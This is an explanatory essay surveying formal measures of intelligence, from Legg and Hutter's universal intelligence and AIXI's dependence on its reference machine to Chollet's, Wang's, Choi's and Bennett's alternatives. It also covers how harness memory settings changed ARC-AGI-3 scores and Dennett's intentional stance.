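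The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is its expected reward in each environment, multiplied by the environment's weight and added up over the set $E$ of all the environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

An environment can be complex without being difficult, for example if it sends intricate observations but gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity anyway, because they want the measure to reward agents, on average, for preferring simple explanations. They accept that this preference will sometimes fail. In one of their examples, a questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" He hands over the note if the player says yes and keeps it if the player says no. By the thirteenth note, a sensible player is saying yes every time, without knowing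 that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and live, but Legg and Hutter still count the sensible player as more intelligent.

### Ranking some simple agents

Legg and Hutter argue that some agents clearly score higher than others, even when their exact scores are unknown. They expect an agent that acts at random to score lowest, at least among agents that are not trying to fail. A basic learner does better because many environments contain some regularity that even a simple agent can exploit. This learner keeps a table of how much reward each action has earned after each observation, takes the action that looks best 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise.

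The basic learner has trouble with a game in which the agent can go "up" or "down" and is rewarded for doing the opposite of its previous action, because its table does not include that action. An agent whose table covers the last two cycles can learn to alternate and can also adapt to anything the basic learner can, so it ranks higher. An agent that plans one step further ahead ranks higher still. It can succeed in a playground game where resting gives a small reward in every cycle, while climbing a slide gives no reward at first, but sliding down then gives sixteen times the reward for resting.

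Deep Blue ranks below the basic learner. It is superb at chess, but chess is only one environment, and its weight is small because its rules take a fairly long program. Elsewhere Deep Blue misses even trivial patterns. Legg and Hutter do not work out whether it beats the random agent, which would depend on what Deep Blue sends when its input is not a chess position. If it always sent the same signal, it would earn nothing in the alternating game, where random actions earn about half the available reward.

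Legg and Hutter do not prove that this order holds. In the alternating game, for example, the basic learner could do worse than the random agent, because it tends to repeat an action that was just rewarded, and that game never rewards repetition. The basic learner ranks higher only if such environments carry less weight than the ones where learning helps.

### AIXI

AIXI, which Hutter devised before the measure existed, is the agent with the highest possible score. It starts by using each computable environment's weight, $2^{-K(\mu)}$, as that environment's probability. As observations arrive, it drops environments that contradict them and adjusts the probabilities of the rest. Before each action it considers every possible future, works out how much reward to expect from each course of action, and takes the first step of the best one. In the two-coins game, it would begin with some probability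 for fair coins, some for biased coins, and some for stranger possibilities, such as coins that change after a hundred rounds. After a long run of heads, most of the probability would be on environments that produce many heads.

Nobody can run AIXI, because $K$ is not computable. To be sure of finding the shortest program for an environment, one would have to run every shorter program and check that none works. Some never stop, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which. A search can therefore keep finding shorter programs without ever confirming that it has found the shortest. Even if someone supplied the values of $K$, working through all the possible futures would take far too much computation to be practical.

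A computable agent can still come as close as one likes to AIXI's score. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this with an agent that has AIXI's first $k$ responses stored in a table and then acts arbitrarily. If $k$ is large enough, the later rewards hardly affect the score. The table exists mathematically, but there is no general way to compute its entries.

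### Essence and function

That agent is close to Ned Block's look-up machine. In their response to Block, Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional". They would count an enormous table as highly intelligent if it did well across a wide range of environments, and they "simply do not care" how it does so. They say much the same about the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules. Understanding matters to them only if it affects performance.

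Elsewhere they seem to claim more, writing that any definition "must encompass the essence of human intelligence". In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) quote them as calling their verbal formula "the essence of intelligence in its most general form".

Their arguments mostly support the functional claim, which is a specification. The equation follows a mainstream informal definition, ranks simple agents sensibly, and gives very high scores only to agents that would be extremely useful. These are good reasons to adopt it as an explication in Carnap's sense. An essence claim would also need to explain why an agent is intelligent. Block and Searle would look for that explanation inside the agent, which the equation does not describe.

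### A few bits can reverse a ranking

Although Legg and Hutter list objectivity among the measure's virtues, they admit that the relative intelligence of two agents can change with the reference machine. The measure has some protection from a result called the invariance theorem. If $U$ and $U'$ are two universal machines, some program makes $U'$ imitate $U$, much as an interpreter lets a computer run programs written in another language. Any program for $U$ then runs on $U'$ with the interpreter in front of it, so switching machines adds at most the interpreter's length to the complexity of anything. The same is true in the other direction, so there is a constant $c$ such that, for every object $x$,

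$$|K_U(x) - K_{U'}(x)| \le c$$

The constant makes little difference when one string has a complexity of a thousand bits and another a billion. But each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a shift of $c$ bits can multiply or divide the weight by $2^c$, which is about a million if $c$ is 20. The theorem allows some weights to rise while others fall, so the order of the agents can change, which it couldn't if all the weights changed by the same factor.

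Suppose there are only two environments, A and B. Agent 1 earns 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, and Agent 2 earns 0.2 in A and 0.8 in B. On one reference machine, A has a complexity of 3 bits and B has 6, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/64. Agent 1 then scores $0.9/8 + 0.1/64 \approx 0.114$. Another machine swaps the two complexities.

| | $K(A)=3$, $K(B)=6$ | $K(A)=6$, $K(B)=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.114 | 0.027 |
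| Agent 2 | 0.038 | 0.103 |

The ranking reverses even though the agents are the same and each environment's complexity changes by only 3 bits. Agent 1 leads by 0.7 in A and Agent 2 leads by 0.7 in B, so the agent that leads in the environment with the shorter program ranks higher, even if that program is shorter by only one bit. Each ranking is correct relative to its reference machine.

### Rigging the machine

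*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) proves that differences like this need not even out in a sum over infinitely many environments. For any computable environment $\mu$ and any margin $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a reference machine on which the score of every agent $\pi$ lies between $V_\mu^\pi/2$ and $V_\mu^\pi/2 + \varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, an agent's score on that machine depends almost entirely on how it performs in $\mu$.

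On his machine, the program "1" runs $\mu$. Programs that start with between 1 and $n$ zeros and then a 1 never finish. Every other program starts with $n+1$ zeros, after which the machine behaves like an ordinary one. The environment $\mu$ therefore has a complexity of 1 bit and a weight of 1/2, while every other environment needs a program at least $n+1$ bits longer than on the ordinary machine. With $n = 20$, all the other environments have a combined weight of less than a millionth. If $\mu$ is chess, Deep Blue easily outscores the learners that Legg and Hutter ranked above it.

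Hibbard concluded that the measure needs a restriction on reference machines, which Legg and Hutter had mentioned only as one possible approach. He also pointed out that on any reference machine, a finite set of environments, which depends on the machine, determines nearly all of the score.

### No free lunch

Giving every environment the same weight has a problem that David Wolpert and William Macready identified in 1997. Their "no free lunch" theorem concerns optimisation, the search for the best solution to a problem, and implies that all methods do equally well on average over all finite problems.

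Hibbard proved a version of the no-free-lunch theorem for intelligence measures. His environments are finite-state machines, each with a table that gives the next state, observation and reward for every state and action. He assumed that an environment never returns to an earlier state during the test, and he gave the same weight to all environments with the same number of states. Every agent then gets the same score, the plain average of the possible rewards. If the only rewards are 0 and 1, an agent that learns well and one that chooses its actions by tossing a coin both score 0.5.

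The proof pairs each environment that gives a reward of 0 for a certain action in a certain state with another in the collection that gives a reward of 1 there and is otherwise identical. An agent cannot tell the two apart before it takes that action in that state, so it reaches that point equally often in both. It therefore misses a reward in the first environment that it gains in the second, and the same is true of every other state and action. Hibbard defends the ban on repeated states by citing the second law of thermodynamics, since the universe never repeats a state if some irreversible process is always occurring somewhere.

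Before Hibbard's paper, Edmonds had argued from the original theorem that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter answered that the theorem assumes equal weights, which they do not use. This is correct, but it also shows how much their ranking depends on the weights. In Hibbard's collection of environments, the past does not help predict the future, so learning is useless. Learning helps only if the weights favour environments where the past does help. Any useful measure therefore has to be biased, and its defenders have to explain why its bias is a good one.

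### AIXI with a bad prior

AIXI also needs a reference machine, because its prior (the probabilities it starts from) uses the weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as "completely and essentially uniquely defined", but in 2015 Leike and Hutter showed how much still depends on the choice of machine. They discount later rewards and admit slightly more environments than the 2007 definition does, but these differences do not affect the main ideas.

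Their main construction, the "dogmatic prior", works for any computable policy, which is a rule of behaviour that a program can follow, such as "do nothing". They prove that some reference machine makes AIXI follow the policy as long as the policy's expected reward, by ordinary standards, stays above a small threshold $\varepsilon$.

The proof adds one environment to an ordinary mixture of all the environments. The new environment behaves exactly like the mixture while the agent follows the policy, but if the agent ever departs from it, the reward is 0 forever, an outcome called hell. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the new environment gets about 99% of the probability. An agent that follows the policy never sees evidence against hell, so this probability never falls. Departing then has an expected reward of at most about 0.0099, while doing nothing is worth more than 0.01, so AIXI does nothing.

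*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a standard reply to worries about the reference machine in prediction. The choice of machine matters only for short sequences, because with enough data the predictions stop depending on it. A predictor could even start with all of existing science as data. This reply works when the predictor's guesses don't affect what it observes next. AIXI's actions, however, do affect what it observes, and it learns the value of the actions it takes but generally not of those it never tries. Leike and Hutter describe a task that rewards AIXI for each bit it predicts correctly. With a dogmatic prior, AIXI might get only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random.

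AIXI's score can therefore be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible if the tester uses an ordinary machine and AIXI a dogmatic one. AIXI can also fail when it uses an ordinary machine, if the tester's machine puts nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action earns the maximum reward forever. AIXI then scores at most $\varepsilon$, and any agent that starts differently scores at least $1-\varepsilon$. For every computable policy, including "do nothing", there is also a machine on which it scores within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum.

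If agents have a fixed lifetime, some reference machine gives them all the same intelligence score, even without Hibbard's equal weights. Leike and Hutter build this machine by scrambling each of the agent's actions with a random bit before it takes effect, so the agent's choices don't affect its expected reward.

Two agents might still rank in the same order whatever the weights. If Agent 1 had done at least as well as Agent 2 in both A and B, and better in one of them, it would have stayed ahead on any machine. An agent that no other agent beats in this way is "Pareto optimal", and Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is. Leike and Hutter later proved that every other agent is too, if all computable environments count. If one agent beats another in some environment, the two must act differently at some point in it. There is another environment that leads both agents to that point, then gives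 the maximum reward forever if the agent does what the loser would do, and nothing if it does anything else, so the loser wins there. Together with Hibbard's construction, this means that any two agents whose expected rewards ever differ can rank in either order, depending on the machine.

Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory", though it may still serve as a gold standard for AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-authored, still treats "Universal AI" as the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence and calls it theoretically well understood. This view is compatible with Leike and Hutter's 2015 results if one adds "given a reference machine".

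More exploration would help AIXI somewhat. A variant by Tor Lattimore approaches the best achievable reward, on average over time, whatever reference machine it uses. But it must try actions that it rates as very likely to reduce its reward or be dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by entering a trap, where rewards are low but it is easy to get the best reward still available. Improving the agent does not make the measure less dependent on its reference machine.

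### Looking for a natural machine

The machines in these proofs are contrived, so an obvious reply is that testers should use a natural one. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the machine's complexity, for example its number of internal states and symbols. Such a limit would probably exclude a machine with the rules of chess built in. Legg and Hutter also expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, which can deal with a wide range of environments.

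Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural", though. Markus Müller imagined universal machines simulating one another at random, with short interpreters more likely than long ones, and looked for the long-run probability of each machine. He found that no stable probabilities exist. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* compares the problem to agreeing on a natural way to encode information, which sounds easier but leaves the same difficulty.

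Another idea is to pick an ordinary machine and accept only others that have short interpreters to and from it. Leike and Hutter object that this just moves the problem to the choice of the ordinary machine. Judging by their figures, it would also let in some bad machines. For a dogmatic prior with a threshold of one in a thousand, the interpreter in one direction needs at most 10 bits. The length of the interpreter in the other direction depends partly on the complexity of the policy AIXI gets stuck with, which can be as simple as doing nothing.

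*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) makes the more radical proposal of using the physical universe as the reference machine. The complexity of a message is then the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. The paper also reports that Ray Solomonoff, whose theory of prediction AIXI extends, had found an objective machine but rejected it because it contained no prior information. He thought subjectivity was desirable. That makes sense for a predictor, which should use whatever prior information is available, but it is less attractive in a measure of intelligence, because two testers with different knowledge could rank the same agents differently.

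Hibbard would restrict the environments instead. He proposes writing them as programs in an ordinary programming language, with a minimum and maximum length, and using numbers for the actions and observations. The minimum length is meant to stop a few tiny programs from dominating the score. The numbers make the environments more like the physical world, where similar situations tend to have similar outcomes, so an agent can learn from them. This deliberately skews the measure towards our world, much like MIRI's suggestion to weight environments by human concerns. It seems the most practical of these proposals, but it abandons the aim of a measure that favours no particular kind of world.

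### The appeal to Occam's razor

Agreement on a reference machine would not explain why environments with short programs should count for more. Dominitz and Manski like judging intelligence by performance in many environments but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They find "simplicity" vague and know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. In their view, science suggests that simplicity and complexity coexist, as when binary chips connect to form the internet. They accept that simplicity can matter when comparing how much computation algorithms need. They also cite Sterkenburg's recent defence of Occam's razor as a means to successful learning, which does not assume that the truth is simple. An argument of that kind would not show that simple environments are more probable.

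The complaint about vagueness is a little unfair to Legg and Hutter, because Kolmogorov complexity is exact once a machine is chosen. But they have no exact rule for choosing the machine, so some of the vagueness remains. The complaint about foundations is stronger. A defender could reply that some preference for short programs is unavoidable, because a finite amount of weight is spread over infinitely many environments, and so, as Hibbard notes, the weights have to approach zero as complexity grows. But this barely constrains the environments that dominate the score. Hibbard thinks longer programs arguably deserve more weight, because the programs are the questions in an intelligence test, and longer programs pose harder questions.

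Dominitz and Manski prefer to start from decision theory. A decision maker should first discard any action if another does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Several actions usually remain, and they think there are reasonable ways to choose among them but no single best way. Applying the same procedure to agents across all computable environments would discard none of them, because Leike and Hutter proved that no agent beats another in this way. The procedure could help with a smaller set of environments, but someone would have to choose that set.

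### Bennett's alternative to simplicity

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, tries to do without the reference machine. He argues that software has no behaviour of its own, because what a program does depends on the hardware or interpreter that runs it, so a claim about the performance of AIXI alone is subjective. He sees this problem with AIXI as a symptom of "computational dualism", his name for treating software as a mind separate from its hardware, after Descartes's division between mind and body.

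Bennett replaces simplicity with "weakness". Among the rules that fit its examples exactly, a learner should choose the one that permits the most. If the possible answers so far have been the numbers from 1 to 9, and the correct ones were 2, 4, 6 and 8, the rules "even" and "even and below ten" both fit, but "even" is weaker because it permits more numbers. In a language with one short word for "even and below ten", that rule might be the simpler one, but it would still permit the same numbers. Bennett therefore describes simplicity as a property of form and weakness as a property of function. He cites his own earlier proof that the weakest correct rule is the most likely to carry over to new tasks.

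The proof depends on a vocabulary, the set of basic facts that a system can represent, because a rule's weakness is the number of statements in that vocabulary that satisfy it. Bennett gets an upper bound on intelligence by letting the vocabulary contain every fact about the environment, though he admits that no one could build a system that reaches it. He also assumes that all tasks are equally likely, arguing that any other assumption would mean that the environment prefers some goals to others.

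Bennett's proposal removes the choice of programming language, but it still weights tasks by treating them all as equally likely. Those weights would change if someone divided the world into states differently, because the set of tasks would change. People face some tasks far more often than others, and the learner that does best on the common ones may not be the one that always prefers the weakest rule.

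## How the choice of scope, experience and resources changes the measure

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) thinks a tester has to choose a scope, meaning a set of tasks and a value for each, and that the only workable choice for now is tasks that matter to people. He rejects the neutral approach of Legg and Hutter, who wanted a measure that favours no particular kind of world, and of Bennett, who treated all tasks as equally likely.

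Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. If someone tested people on running, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws, the results would correlate, much as scores on mental tests do. But nobody would infer that a fit person can cope with any physical task, such as moving about on the surface of Venus. Chollet thinks human minds are specialised in the same way. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb, one based on picking the farthest point.

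This means that "general" intelligence in people may be general only over the tasks they are likely to think of testing. That is compatible with Legg and Hutter's measure, which does not require people to score near the maximum.

### Chollet's measure: efficiency in acquiring skill

Chollet mainly criticises AI research for measuring skill. A developer can make a program skilled at chess by writing in expert knowledge or supplying unlimited practice games, but the program may be useless at everything else. Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people, because nobody is born knowing chess. A strong player must have learned it, and could probably have learned other things. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a scope of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising from that experience.

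Chollet separates a learner from the product of its learning. During training, the learner receives situations and feedback from a task and produces a "skill program". After training stops, the skill program is tested without the learner. For example, a method for training neural networks to play video games is a learner, and a finished network that plays one game is a skill program. Chollet attributes skill to the network and intelligence only to the method that produced it.

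Each task has a shortest program that does well enough on the test. Suppose it is 1,000 bits long. If the learner already contains 100 bits of the information in that program before training, its priors are 0.1. If training offers another 400 bits that are relevant and new to the learner, its experience is 0.4. Chollet measures generalisation difficulty by how much of the 1,000-bit program is still missing, given the untrained learner and the shortest program that gets everything right in training. If 500 bits are missing, the difficulty is 0.5.

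The learner earns credit for the task in proportion to difficulty divided by priors plus experience, which here is 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1. If it had needed 900 bits of experience, it would have earned 0.5. Chollet's full formula, with the symbols slightly simplified, is

$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p(C)\,\frac{D_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right]$$

where $D$, $P$ and $E$ are difficulty, priors and experience. The tester chooses $\theta_T$, the level of skill required in task $T$, and $\omega_T$, the value of reaching it. The sum covers every course of training $C$ that brings the learner up to that level, multiplied by its probability, so a learner that succeeds only some of the time loses credit. The average covers all the tasks in the scope.

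Generalisation difficulty is the most unusual part. In Chollet's example, a learner sees the number −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if greater than zero". The test number is −0.1, and its correct label is "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that stored both numbers and copied the label of the nearer one would succeed. Chollet concludes that a system that always produces the simplest program consistent with its data can do well only on tasks with zero generalisation difficulty.

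The example is limited evidence, because the short rule would have been correct if the right answer had been "false". Legg and Hutter also accept that simple explanations sometimes fail, but they reward agents for doing well in worlds where simple explanations mostly work. By contrast, Chollet gives no credit for a task if the simplest behaviour that worked in training is good enough for the test.

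Chollet measures experience by the new information a learner receives, not by hours of practice. Suppose a fast learner masters a task in the first 10 steps of a 100-step course, and a slow learner needs all 100. Chollet counts 10 steps for the fast learner, because the other 90 gave it no new information, and 100 for the slow one. He leaves out computing power, time, energy and the risks a learner takes while gaining experience. He says these could be added for settings where they matter, but he thinks efficiency with information is the most useful thing for AI researchers to measure now.

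The formula shares some problems with universal intelligence. Its three quantities depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute them exactly, and they can change with the reference machine. Chollet notes that the change is at most a constant, but he divides by the length of the solution, so a constant can matter a great deal when the solution is short.

He offers his definition as a guide for research and a basis for new tests, not as the "one true" definition, and he says that many definitions may be valid in different contexts. His definition is therefore a specification, and something like an explication in Carnap's sense.

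His own test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which a solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to new ones. He tried to equalise solvers' priors because the test cannot measure them. The puzzles are meant to require only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which includes the understanding that objects persist and move as wholes and that agents pursue goals, along with basic number and geometry. He avoided language and even arrows because people have to learn what they mean.

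### Wang's scarcity condition

Chollet's measure gives a lower score to a system that needs more experience to reach the same skill. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system that has to act with too little knowledge and time must rely on what it has learned so far. By contrast, an ordinary sorting program has a complete method and needs no experience. AIXI adapts and starts with insufficient knowledge, but it needs unlimited computation, so it seems to fall outside Wang's definition even though it gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure.

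Wang also sorts other definitions of AI by how they require a computer to resemble a person. He describes both the computer and the person as sequences of inputs, internal states and actions.

| Type | What should be similar | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Inputs, internal states and actions | Simulating a brain |
| Behaviour | Inputs and actions | The Turing test |
| Capability | Solutions to particular problems | Counting the human jobs that programs can do |
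| Function | The way one ability, such as learning or planning, turns an input into an action | The chapters of most AI textbooks |
| Principle | The way a whole history of experience turns into behaviour | Theories of rationality, including Hutter's and Wang's own |

Wang thinks these approaches are separate research aims, while some other researchers think they describe different parts of one thing. In his view, progress towards one aim may not be progress towards another. For example, even a perfect simulation of a brain might not behave like a person, because human behaviour also depends on a body and a lifetime of experience.

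The choice of type can also decide whether "superintelligence" makes sense. If intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, machines can keep adding to the set and surpass people. If it is a set of principles, Wang thinks a machine that follows them may be more powerful than a person at some problems but has not reached a higher kind of intelligence. The same machine could therefore surpass human intelligence under the first definition but not under the second.

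But the typology does not settle how to treat resources, since Hutter and Wang both look for principles and still disagree about whether to include scarcity in them. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, suggests that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role in Wang's definition, which would bring it closer to the way people use the word for animals and human experts. For example, a surgeon's intelligence shows partly in how well her operations go, however little she knew when she began.

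### Choi's ratio of outputs to description

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, leaves out goals, rewards and training altogether. The proposed measure, "intelligence density", is

$$\mathcal{I}(S) = \frac{\log N(S)}{C(S)}$$

where $C(S)$ is the number of bits needed to specify a system, including its stored data, and $N(S)$ is the number of independent outputs it can give to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not help to describe the other more briefly.

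Choi estimates that the schoolroom method of multiplication, including the times table, takes about 800 bits to describe. There are about $10^{2n}$ pairs of $n$-digit numbers, and the base-2 logarithm of that is about $6.6n$. Dividing by 800 gives a density of about 0.008 for one-digit numbers and about 8 for thousand-digit numbers. Choi cares more about this growth than about the density at any one size. A system "knows" a domain if its independent outputs increase without limit while its description stays the same length.

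A rock and a river score about zero because their outputs hardly vary or are easy to predict from one another. A pseudo-random number generator also scores about zero because each number determines the next. A single logic gate scores 0.25, but it does not count as knowing in Choi's sense because its domain cannot grow. A stored table of answers counts only as memorising. Chess engines, language models and human brains all count as knowing.

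A circuit that adds 128-bit numbers needs roughly twice as many parts as one that adds 64-bit numbers, so the density of such circuits stays constant as they grow. Choi says that these circuits compute sums without knowing addition, while a short program that adds numbers of any length does know it, even if the two give identical answers on 64-bit numbers. Choi counts the $2^{2n}$ pairs of $n$-bit inputs as independent outputs, although there are only $2^{n+1}-1$ different sums. Counting the sums instead would roughly halve the density but would not change how it scales with $n$, so Choi's conclusion still holds.

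A more serious problem is that the formula leaves out correctness. Choi treats correctness as a separate question that depends on the domain, and calls a system with endless wrong outputs a powerful but poorly calibrated generaliser. But a program that repeats whatever someone types has at least as many independent outputs as the multiplication method and a shorter description, so it would have a higher density. One could say that it knows copying, but few people would call it more intelligent than a program that can multiply. The formula needs to be restricted to correct outputs on worthwhile tasks, which would bring back the choice of scope.

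### Same results, a thousand times the practice

Suppose two programs, Lean and Heavy, solve exactly the same problems. Lean practised on 100 puzzles and has a gigabyte of memory, while Heavy practised on 100,000 and has a terabyte. The definitions differ on whether Heavy is therefore less intelligent.

| Definition | Does the extra practice count against Heavy? | Does the extra memory? |
|---|---|---|
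| Legg and Hutter | No, if it came before the test | No |
| MIRI | Yes, if practice is a resource | Yes |
| Chollet | Yes, if Heavy still had something to learn from it | Only if it held relevant knowledge before training |
| Wang | Not by a fixed amount | Not by a fixed amount |
| Choi | No | Yes for stored data, no for working memory |

Chollet's answer can range from a tie to an enormous gap. With the numbers used earlier, Lean scores 1. If Heavy had learned all it could from its first 100 puzzles, the other 99,900 do not count as experience, so it also scores 1. At the other extreme, Heavy might have learned so slowly that each puzzle still had as much to teach it, on average, as each of Lean's did. Its experience would then be 400 instead of 0.4, and its score about 0.00125. (This assumes the same generalisation difficulty for both, although so much practice would probably leave fewer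 surprises for the test and lower Heavy's score further.)

On Legg and Hutter's measure, the programs tie if they earn the same rewards in every environment, however much memory they use. Heavy would fall behind if it had to practise during the test, because it would miss rewards while learning. Legg and Hutter explain why they ignore memory when discussing a rival test by W. D. Smith, which allowed only problems that a computer can solve without the running time growing too steeply as the problems get larger. They accept that this may be a sensible practical limit, but they don't think it belongs in the definition. They suggest that if a breakthrough let agents solve harder problems, those agents would be more intelligent.

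That is a good argument against excluding hard problems, but it does not show that resources are irrelevant when two agents solve the same problems. A better test is a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person. It would get a person's score on their measure, with no bonus for its much smaller brain. This seems right, since most people would be amazed by the rat without thinking it more intelligent than they are. Yet a pupil who grasps long division after three examples seems brighter than one who needs three thousand, even if both end up equally good at it. The two judgments are compatible if the everyday concept of intelligence takes account of practice but not of brain size, which is close to Chollet's choice.

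Wang's definition does not specify how to weigh either resource. Heavy could be adapting under scarcity just as Lean is, unless it has stored so much that it no longer needs to adapt. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that people can sometimes compare two things without being able to measure them, because there may be no natural unit, or some pairs may have no order. Lean used less of everything, so anyone who gives resources any weight will rank it first. But if Lean had needed more practice and less memory than Heavy, nobody could rank them without deciding how many practice puzzles count as much as a gigabyte of memory.

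### Where does the system end?

Counting a system's memory requires deciding which memory belongs to it. Choi imagines a man who can add only single digits but has a scratchpad. He can multiply numbers of any length by writing down running totals, so he counts as knowing multiplication. Choi says that the system should include everything that contributes to its outputs, but leaves the paper out of the description because it is only working space. Without the paper, the man would soon lose track and couldn't do long multiplication, but a system that includes it grows with the length of the numbers.

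AI researchers ran into this problem in 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, the third generation of Chollet's test. Its turn-based games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. An AI system plays through a harness, the software that shows it each turn and passes on its moves. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reported in July that the official harness deleted the private reasoning of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

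OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, found an even larger gap in September. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. Even with no extra reasoning, Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's context management, so the better memory made more difference than the highest reasoning setting.

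ARC Prize also tested Astra in a set-up where it could write and run code, and Astra built map readers, planners and search programs for each game. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, partly because the people who took the test had no code interpreter or scratchpad. But those people did remember their thinking from the previous move. This is some reason, when comparing the model with people, to let it keep its reasoning from earlier moves but withhold the code tools, which is roughly what the 99.9% set-up did.

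Choosing a system also means choosing when it begins. If the system is Astra after OpenAI trained it, everything it learned in training is prior knowledge on Chollet's account. If the system is the method OpenAI used to train it, the same information is experience, and Astra itself is a skill program, which has skill but no intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a player takes in each game, so its count doesn't depend on this choice. With OpenAI's context management and the maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This shows that Astra needed little experience of the new games, but not how much earlier experience had prepared it for them.

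The choice of boundary also changes the measured cost of human play. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses. It also estimated that the electricity to power a brain for that long would cost about 0.067 cents. The payment is about 19,000 times the electricity cost, although both are for one person's attempt at the same game.

### Facts or purposes?

Much of this disagreement is about purposes. Nobody disputes that Astra got both scores, and ARC Prize presents them as answers to different questions. A company deciding whether to use Astra should care about its score with the memory features the company would have. Someone comparing models from different developers needs the same harness for all of them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many reports, including one of TNW's own, mixed these purposes by setting Astra's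 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

Wang distinguishes a dictionary definition, which describes how people use a word, from a working definition, which sets the aim of a research project. He judges working definitions by Carnap's four criteria and says researchers decide subjectively how much weight each criterion gets. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, notes that Wang argues for his definition alongside his own research project, a reasoning system called NARS. A researcher with a different project may reasonably choose a different definition, though this is no objection to Wang's.

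Facts still matter to the choice. Whether Wang's definition leads to fruitful research is partly a factual question, and so is whether it matches what people mean when they call a crow or a surgeon intelligent. ARC Prize does more than state a purpose when it says that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. This implies that deciding what to write down is part of general intelligence. One could object that people do not normally have to rebuild their thoughts from notes after every move.

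Facts matter even more once people have agreed on what to count. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize expected that an AI system might need many more actions than a person, even in games it could solve. It now reports that brute-force methods still need many more, but that once the most advanced AI systems have worked out the rules, they generally play about as efficiently as people.

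## How the observer's model decides what counts as an agent

Legg and Hutter's measure can be applied only to something already treated as an agent with inputs, outputs and a goal. Similarly, anyone who counts Astra's moves in a game has already assumed that Astra is a player trying to win. The assumption seems harmless when a person sits an IQ test, but with a slime mould or a thermostat, someone has to decide whether there is an agent to measure. Several philosophers and computer scientists argue that the answer depends partly on the observer.

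### Dennett's intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett examines systems whose behaviour people can sometimes explain and predict by attributing beliefs to them. An observer who does this takes what Dennett calls the intentional stance, treating the system as a rational agent and predicting that it will do whatever its beliefs and desires give it reason to do. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts the system's behaviour from the laws of physics and what the system is made of.

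If someone throws a brick at you, a bystander can predict that you will duck, because you can see the brick and don't want it to hit you. The bystander would have no hope of predicting this by tracing the light from the brick to your eyes and the signals from there to your muscles.

The computer scientist Rich Sutton applied this idea to McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Sutton asked how to tell whether something has goals. According to Andy Matuschak's notes, *Rich Sutton*, his answer was that a system seeks a goal if people understand it more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. A house's resident does best to think of the thermostat as trying to maintain a temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its parts, so whether the thermostat has a goal depends on its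 relation to the person describing it.

### Real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, used a simpler example to answer the suggestion that goals are just a convenient fiction. He made six pictures of 900 dots each by the same recipe, ten black dots followed by ten white ones and so on, which produces five black bars. He then added a different amount of random noise to each. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the recipe and a list of exceptions takes fewer, unless the list is so long that it cancels the saving, as in the noisiest picture.

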